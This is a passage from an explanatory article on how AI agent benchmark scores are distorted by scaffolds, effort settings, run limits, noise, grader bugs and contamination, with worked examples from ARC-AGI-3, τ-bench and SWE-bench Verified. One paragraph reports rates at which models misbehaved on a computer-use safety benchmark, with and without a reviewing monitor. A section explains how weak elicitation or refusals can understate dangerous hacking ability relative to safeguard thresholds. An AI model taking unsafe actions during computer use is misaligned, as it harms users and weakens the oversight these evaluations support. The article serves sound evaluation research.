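OpenAI has an obvious interest in that result, but ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, saw the same pattern with Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at six effort levels on games that are not public. In the standard scaffold, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, while the provider's scaffold preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long histories.

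| Effort | Score, standard scaffold (%) | Score, provider's version (%) | Cost, standard scaffold ($ thousand) | Cost, provider's version ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 | 50 | 23 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38 | 21 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48 | 19 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 | 41 | 19 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37 | 18 |
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26 | 17 |

Changing the reasoning effort shifted Astra's score by up to 45 points in the standard scaffold and by about 3 in the other. The scaffold therefore also affects whether extra reasoning looks worthwhile.

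With Astra's standard score, the gap in OpenAI's table can be divided:

99.9 − 7.8 = (62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7)

92.1 = 54.9 + 37.2

If ARC Prize's standard scaffold stayed the same between the two tests, Astra was about 55 points better than Sol under equal conditions, and the change of scaffold added the other 37. The advance is real, but the table overstates it by using Sol's score from a scaffold that OpenAI had already shown to hurt its performance.

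OpenAI's footnotes reveal several other differences:

- On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the Claude scores come from the benchmark's official settings and not from Anthropic's modified version. On BenchCAD, a design benchmark, they include three modifications by Anthropic.
- On FrontierCode, Astra received an extra message about writing clean code, similar to one it gets in Codex.
- On ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, the scores listed for Claude Fable belong to Claude Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards.

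The number of attempts can also differ between columns. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. Astra leads by about 30 points when both models get the same number of attempts, but comparing its four-attempt score with Sol's one-attempt score would show a lead of 43 points. OpenAI did not make that comparison. For an earlier Google model, *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* reports that the Gemini scores use no voting or parallel attempts except where noted. Most of the rivals' scores, however, come from their developers, who may follow other rules.

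### Why the direction of the error matters for safety

A customer who relies on an inflated score buys a disappointing product. An understated score can do more harm when it comes from a test of dangerous abilities, because the developer may release the model without the safeguards it needs. If a company requires stronger protections once a model solves half of a set of hacking tasks, and a poor scaffold lowers a model's score from 60% to 40%, the model stays under the limit. After its release, people who want to misuse it can build a better scaffold.

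In 2024, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI abilities, nearly saturated a hacking benchmark with a plain agent, although earlier work on the same benchmark had scored far lower. A reader of the earlier results could have concluded that models were poor hackers, when the researchers had not yet found a good way to run them. Starace cites a 2025 forecasting study that reported a similar gap in ordinary programming, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

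Limits on a run can hide an ability just as a poor scaffold can. In its launch material for Astra, OpenAI reports a new test in which agents try to exploit recent flaws in the Chrome browser. Sol scored 5.5%, which OpenAI calls an artefact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit. Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Astra scored 39.0%, so using Sol's lower score overstates Astra's improvement and understates the danger Sol poses.

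Refusals have the same effect, because a model that declines a hacking task scores zero on it even if it could complete it. Anthropic therefore runs some tests on Mythos 5.1, which lacks Fable 5.1's safeguards, to measure the underlying ability.

A failure shows only that the model didn't complete the task with one scaffold and one budget, so safety evaluators should treat a low score as a lower bound on the model's capability and report how hard they tried to raise it. They should try about as hard as a determined attacker would, which probably means more than a few hours with a default scaffold.

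Scaffolds also affect tests of how safely a model behaves. On OpenAI's internal benchmark of computer-use safety, Sol misbehaved in 22.0% of cases and Astra in 2.4%. With a reviewing system that checks risky actions, the rates fell to 4.3% and 1.8%. Sol therefore misbehaved about nine times as often as Astra without the reviewer, but only 2.4 times as often with it. The results without the reviewer are more informative about the models themselves, while those with it better reflect what users who have it switched on will experience.

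### One common scaffold or the best for each model

ARC Prize defends its standard scaffold by arguing that every model faces the same minimal interface, so differences in score come from the models. That holds only if the interface suits all the models about equally. A model trained to keep its reasoning between steps loses more performance than others when the scaffold deletes that reasoning. Opus 4.5 scored below its predecessor on CORE-Agent, which was also a shared scaffold.

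A common scaffold can also suit the benchmark too well. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has agents write research reports and measures how much relevant knowledge the reports cover. Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.5% with its own web search and 47.9% in the researchers' common scaffold. But that scaffold searched only Wikipedia, and the grading criteria came from Wikipedia articles, so the model may have scored higher because the scaffold sent it straight to the source of the answers.

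The alternative is to run each model in the best scaffold anyone has found for it. This comes closer to showing what the model can do and is better for risk assessment. When used to rank models, however, it rewards the developer who spent the most time tuning. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks on scaffolds for two of its models and less on the others. Taking the best of many scaffolds also favours lucky runs, and the chosen scaffold may contain hints that work only on that benchmark.

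Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a leaderboard meant to predict performance in ordinary use should fix the scaffold that people will use, while one meant to find a model's maximum should try several scaffolds and report the best score. ARC Prize has decided to publish both kinds of score for ARC-AGI-3, labelled as such. Kapoor's team is considering scaffolds matched to particular models, after finding that it could no longer assume the two were only loosely connected.

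If the budget allows, it is better to publish results for both a common scaffold and each model's best scaffold. For coding, the common scaffold could be a plain loop such as mini-swe-agent. To find the best scaffold, evaluators should try the same number of alternatives for every model, with equal budgets, and rerun the winner to reduce the effect of luck on its score. If one model leads in both comparisons, its lead doesn't depend on the choice of scaffold. If the order changes, as it did for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, neither comparison shows which model is better apart from its scaffold.

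Readers can make that check only if each score comes with its test conditions. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard, which tracks how code quality declines over repeated changes, lists the scaffold, its version number and the effort level in every row. It has separate entries for GPT-6 Astra in Codex 0.153.3 at "xhigh" effort and in Codex 0.159.2 at "medium" effort.

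## Noise, grading errors and attempts at replication

Matching the model, scaffold and budget makes a comparison fair, but the scores can still differ by chance, and the grader can be wrong. On several well-known benchmarks, each of these errors is larger than the score gaps between agents ranked next to each other.

### How large a gap must be

A benchmark's tasks are only a sample of the tasks its authors might have chosen. The standard error measures how much a score would typically shift if they had drawn another sample of the same size. For an agent that solves a share p of n tasks, it is

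√(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 70% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 points.

Suppose two teams test two agents on separate sets of 500 tasks. Both scores contain this error, so the standard error of the gap between them is √2 times as large, or about 2.9 points. By the usual convention, a gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, here 5.7 points, which happens by chance only one time in twenty when the agents are equally good. With 50 tasks each, the scores must differ by 18 points, and a one-point gap would be significant only with about 16,000 tasks each.

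Most papers test both agents on the same tasks, and then a smaller gap can be significant. Tasks that both agents solve, or both fail, carry no information about which one is better. If b tasks are solved only by the first agent and c only by the second, the gap is (b − c) / n, and when it is small its standard error is about

√(b + c) / n

Two agents that each solve 70% of the tasks would disagree on 42% of them if their results were independent. Real agents disagree less because they tend to find the same tasks hard. If they disagree on 50 of the 500 tasks, the standard error is 1.4 points and a gap of 2.8 points is significant. The first agent would have that lead if it solved 32 of those 50 tasks and the second solved the other 18. A reader needs both agents' results on every task to make this calculation, not just their overall scores.

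Dong and colleagues, who had shown that ALE-Bench's top models tie when graded against the median human, compared agents task by task on the September 2026 leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified. Their test detects a true gap of 6.3 points four times out of five. This figure is higher than 2.8 points because the test corrects for comparing many pairs at once, and because it would detect a true gap exactly at the threshold only half the time. The top ten agents spanned 3.6 points, and none of the 45 pairs differed significantly. The top ten on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 also tied.

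Two years earlier, the top ten scores on SWE-bench Verified had spanned 19.2 points and formed three distinguishable groups. Dong and colleagues recommend that leaderboards publish such groups instead of ranks.

### Reporting the best of several runs

An agent's score also varies from run to run. Averaging several runs reduces this noise, but not the error from the choice of tasks. Reporting only the best run biases the score upward. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. A team can introduce the same kind of bias without meaning to if it reruns its agent after a disappointing score and stops after a good one.

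Kapoor and colleagues re-tested the search agent LATS and a single GPT-4 call on HumanEval, running each five times. LATS averaged 88.0% and GPT-4 averaged 89.6%. LATS's best run reached 91.5%, so a paper that compared that run with GPT-4's average would show LATS 1.9 points ahead instead of 1.6 points behind.

Comparing the best run of each system is still biased, because it favours the system whose scores vary more. LATS stays ahead of GPT-4's best run, which scored 90.9%, but LATS's runs spanned 9 points and GPT-4's only 3. The same bias makes program search pick lucky scaffolds. Picking the best run this way also differs from legitimate best-of-n sampling, because the team chooses it using the benchmark's own grades, which no user would have.

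### Rerunning published agents

Kapoor and colleagues also compared their reruns with the scores in the original papers.

| System | Published (%) | Mean of five reruns (%) | Range of reruns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATS (GPT-4) | 94.4 | 88.0 | 82.3–91.5 |
| LATS (GPT-3.5) | 83.8 | 80.4 | 78.7–83.5 |
| LDB, Reflexion writes, GPT-3.5 debugs | 95.1 | 88.9 | 86.6–91.5 |
| LDB, GPT-4 writes, GPT-3.5 debugs | 89.6 | 91.0 | 89.0–92.1 |
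| LDB (GPT-3.5) | 82.9 | 80.2 | 78.7–82.9 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 91.0 | 87.8 | 86.0–90.9 |
| GPT-4, single call (baseline) | 75.0 | 89.6 | 87.8–90.9 |

Four of the six published agent scores are higher than the best of that system's five reruns. Another run of the same system would beat all five one time in six, so chance would explain one such score out of six. But two of the four exceed the best rerun by less than one problem, so the strong evidence comes from LATS with GPT-4 and the version of LDB that debugs Reflexion's programs. The baseline's published score of 75.0%, by contrast, is almost 13 points below its worst rerun.

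Changes in the models don't explain these differences. With the June 2023 model versions, the single GPT-4 call never scored below 84.8%, and LATS with GPT-4 scored 83.5%, even further from its published result.

Kapoor and colleagues found several causes in the code. LATS's developers had checked some programs against only part of HumanEval's tests, so wrong programs passed. This added about 3 points to LATS's score, nearly half of the difference. LATS's developers had also left out four of the 164 problems, and Reflexion's had left out three, but neither paper mentioned the omissions.

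The WebArena evaluation of the web agent SteP omits eight tasks for unclear reasons, and its logs mark some failures as successes. One task was to post a question in a forum about Pittsburgh. The site blocked the post because the agent had posted too often, and the agent correctly reported that it couldn't continue, but the log records a success. These posting limits affected 30 of SteP's 129 Reddit tasks. They also make scores depend on task order, since an agent that attempts all the posting tasks in a row is more likely to hit the limit.

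Kapoor and colleagues attribute many of the discrepancies to missing standards rather than careless developers. HumanEval was designed to test models, and three of its problems contain no example tests. Teams whose agents needed such tests improvised in different ways. High costs also discourage repeated runs. SWE-agent's developers capped spending at $4 per task. At that limit, a single run of SWE-bench could cost more than $8,000.

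### Runs that nobody graded

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* presents a shared harness intended partly to eliminate common implementation bugs. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) recomputed parts of that leaderboard and the τ²-bench leaderboard from their public records, without running any agent, and found further errors in both.

The most consequential case concerned τ-bench's airline tasks. On the 41 tasks whose solution reads or changes the database, the leaderboard's general-purpose agent scored 13 points lower than a scaffold written for the benchmark, pooled over nine models. A reader could easily conclude that a general design lowers accuracy.

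τ-bench's grader runs only after a conversation ends, which happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The general agent often sent a closing message and quit without triggering either ending, so the grader never ran and the harness recorded the run as a failure. The grader scored 98% of the specialised agent's runs but only 51% of the general agent's.

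Liu graded the remaining runs by replaying the agent's recorded actions under the benchmark's own rules. The general agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, closing the gap with the specialised agent. With o4-mini, for example, it rose from 18% to 38%, compared with 41% for the specialised agent. The general agent still trailed with seven of the nine models, but most of those gaps were only a few points, too small to interpret with 40 to 82 runs per model.

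Most of the added passes came from tasks that leave the database unchanged, which an agent can pass by doing nothing. The corrected 43% is therefore a poor measure of the general agent's ability, though both agents are now graded by the same rule. Liu also found 23 ungraded runs in which the agent had correctly made a database change that the task required but received no credit.

Missing grades also help explain how some agents on this leaderboard could score lower than an agent that does nothing. DeepSeek R1's score on the 41 tasks rises from 10% to 24% when every run is counted.

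Many of the leaderboard's costs were wrong too. The harness often logged a model call twice, once in a wrapper library and once in the provider's software that the library used, and added the two. Of 134 runs with logs, 70 showed exactly double their true token use and 46 showed the right amount. One run with Claude Opus 4.1 is listed at $149.98 but cost $74.99.

This error changed the shape of the cost-accuracy chart because it doubled the costs of some systems and not others. On SciCode, the leaderboard shows correct costs for the single-call runs but about twice the actual cost for most agent runs. The o3 agent that appeared to cost 64 times as much as a single call to o4-mini for the same score may therefore have cost about 32 times as much.

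A third error affects anyone who studies the logs. The grader replays the reference solution to find the correct final state of the database, and the harness recorded those steps as the agent's own. Liu found such steps in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the log shows a complete, correct solution even though the agent had used no tools.

Liu reported these three errors in September 2026. The maintainers reproduced all of them on their own archive and added warnings to the site, dated 5 October. By early November they had not yet recalculated the costs, and the archived records were unchanged.

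According to the leaderboard's page *TAU-bench Airline*, the team had already withdrawn another agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's worked examples included tasks from the test. Of the benchmark's 50 tasks, 24 have known faults in their grading or wording, according to the page *τ-bench (airline, original)*. A cleaner subset of 26 tasks is available, but with so few tasks the standard error of a score near 50% is about 10 percentage points.

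### When a corrected grader reorders a leaderboard

Regrading saved runs with a new grader can keep old scores comparable, but it can also introduce new errors. τ²-bench corrected the grading of its banking tasks and announced that scores from before and after the change were not comparable. In Liu's analysis, the correction moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

In another release, the developers changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks without such a warning. When Liu regraded four older files of airline runs, the changes in score ranged from −7 to +2.5 points, and two models switched ranks.

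The largest shifts came from a fault in the regrading command. For four files of telecom runs, it misread the recording mode and rebuilt the test environment without the customer's tools. Scores for those files fell by 59 to 82 points. The command printed warnings but no error, and still produced a score. The developers of τ²-bench had not replied to Liu by 3 November.

### Wrong verdicts in both directions

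Liu took each benchmark's grading rule as given and checked how the software applied it. Other auditors have checked whether the verdicts were right. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks of web and desktop tasks had marked as failures. Two language models reviewed every run, including its screenshots. Two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed.

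The reviewers concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 of the wrongly graded runs the agent had completed the task, and in 7 the task was impossible. One task on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. Five of the 23 WebArena verdicts were wrong because the grader rejected acceptable answers. On WorkArena, which checks records in business software, the reviewers found all 24 verdicts correct.

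Such errors can change a score considerably. If an agent scores 40% and the grader wrongly rejected 10.7% of the runs it marked as failures, the true success rate is about 46%, provided that every pass is genuine. The 15.3% figure is uncertain, since the share of wrong verdicts on the 104 shared runs ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% depending on the reviewer. *VeriCUA* (2026) offers some independent support from OSWorld. Its automatic checker passed 28 runs that the official grader had failed, and the official grader was wrong about roughly 18 of them.

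The audit of failures can't show how often graders accept bad work. *Veritas* (2026) describes a search for both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers, in which a language model read the grading code and wrote candidate answers to test it. For 27 of 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, the grader accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. Of 158 findings that survived further checks, 91 were flaws that made a grader too lenient and 29 were flaws that made one too strict. One grader judged a statistical script by searching its text for five patterns, all of which could appear in a single line of code that never runs.

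SWE-bench Verified's tests are also too lenient. Dong and colleagues used results from a strengthened set of tests, which rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches. The rejection rate ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% among the top 30 agents. Even after allowing for sampling noise, the rate differed between agents by about 2 points, while the scores of neighbouring agents in the top ten typically differ by only 0.2 to 0.4 points.

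Better tests helped identify the strongest agents: the number that could not be separated from the leader fell from 23 to 5. But they did not produce a reliable order within the groups. Correcting the verdicts reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been exactly tied, but removing the same share of passes at random also reversed about 8. A one-place lead on this leaderboard therefore means almost nothing with either set of tests.

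### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark, because many tests rejected correct solutions and models had seen some of the answers in training.

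At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One task asked for a program to read Python's type hints, and the tests imported a function named "get_annotation" that the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.
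- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% fault rate is not an estimate of the rate across the whole benchmark. It represents about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500.

A model that remembers the original fix can pass such tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for. A later version of the software introduced that parameter, and GPT-5.2 mentioned it in its reasoning. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task, using up to 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

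This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores. Claude Opus 5 later scored 97.0%, leaving only 15 tasks unsolved. If the tests were unchanged, it passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible. It may have memorized the fixes or guessed the unstated requirements, or the reviewers may have been too pessimistic.

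OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. An automated review with a final human check found 27.4% broken, and a separate group of engineers found 34.1%. Some faults inflate scores instead of lowering them, because tests that cover too little can let incomplete fixes pass. This was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the tasks, while the automated review put the figure at 4.1%.

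*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) dates the second reversal to July 2026, five months after the first. Ganhotra objects that OpenAI published its conclusions both times but not its verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, other researchers cannot recompute old scores using only the sound tasks.

### What a replicable comparison must publish

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi checked how much information benchmark papers give about their own tests. They scored twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four older ones for models. The scores covered five fields: the benchmark's version and subset, the scaffold and software environment, the model's settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older ones 0.66.

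None of the eight agent papers reported the tokens, time or money its runs used, though the AgentBench paper gave an approximate number of calls. None specified its software environment exactly.

The audit was a pilot in which one auditor scored each paper in a single pass, using only the abstract and the code repository for OSWorld and MLE-bench. SWE-bench's low score of 0.20 is partly due to a harsh rule that marked it down for not describing a scaffold, although it tested single calls and had no scaffold to describe. The audited papers introduce benchmarks, and papers that claim a better agent may disclose more or less than these do.

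The errors that auditors and replicators have found suggest what a comparison between an agent and a baseline must include at a minimum:

- Authors should state the benchmark's version and list every task they left out, with the reason. Readers of the LATS and Reflexion papers could not have known that the scores covered different sets of problems.
- They should give the model's exact version, its settings and the date of the runs, because providers can change the model behind a name.
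- They should publish the scaffold's code, prompts and limits, with a fingerprint of the software environment. A version label isn't enough, because someone can later attach it to different software.
- They should run the baseline themselves under the same conditions and publish its details too.
- They should report how many runs they made, with the average and the spread, and say so if a score is the best of several.
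- They should name the grader's version and report what share of the runs it graded. "30%, with 51% of runs graded" would have warned readers about the general agent on τ-bench.
- They should report input and output tokens, counting each call once, and the cost at dated prices.
- They should publish the result of every run on every task, for the agent and the baseline.
- They should describe known faults in the tasks and any checks for leaked answers. Ganhotra also asks for a second score on the cleaner part of a benchmark where one exists.

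Publishing the results for every task lets a reader calculate error bars, compare two agents task by task, and rescore both when someone finds a faulty test. Complete logs are even more useful if they record whether the agent, the simulated user or the grader took each action. Publishing the code is necessary but not sufficient, because rerunning it reproduces its errors.

Most of this takes little effort once the harness records it automatically. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote patches of about 30 lines that make two open-source agent tools save a record of the settings, costs and failures at the end of each run. Future models might also train on the tasks and answers in complete logs. To reduce this risk, the Princeton team encrypts the logs it publishes and provides a script to decrypt them, which Liu used to find the ungraded runs.
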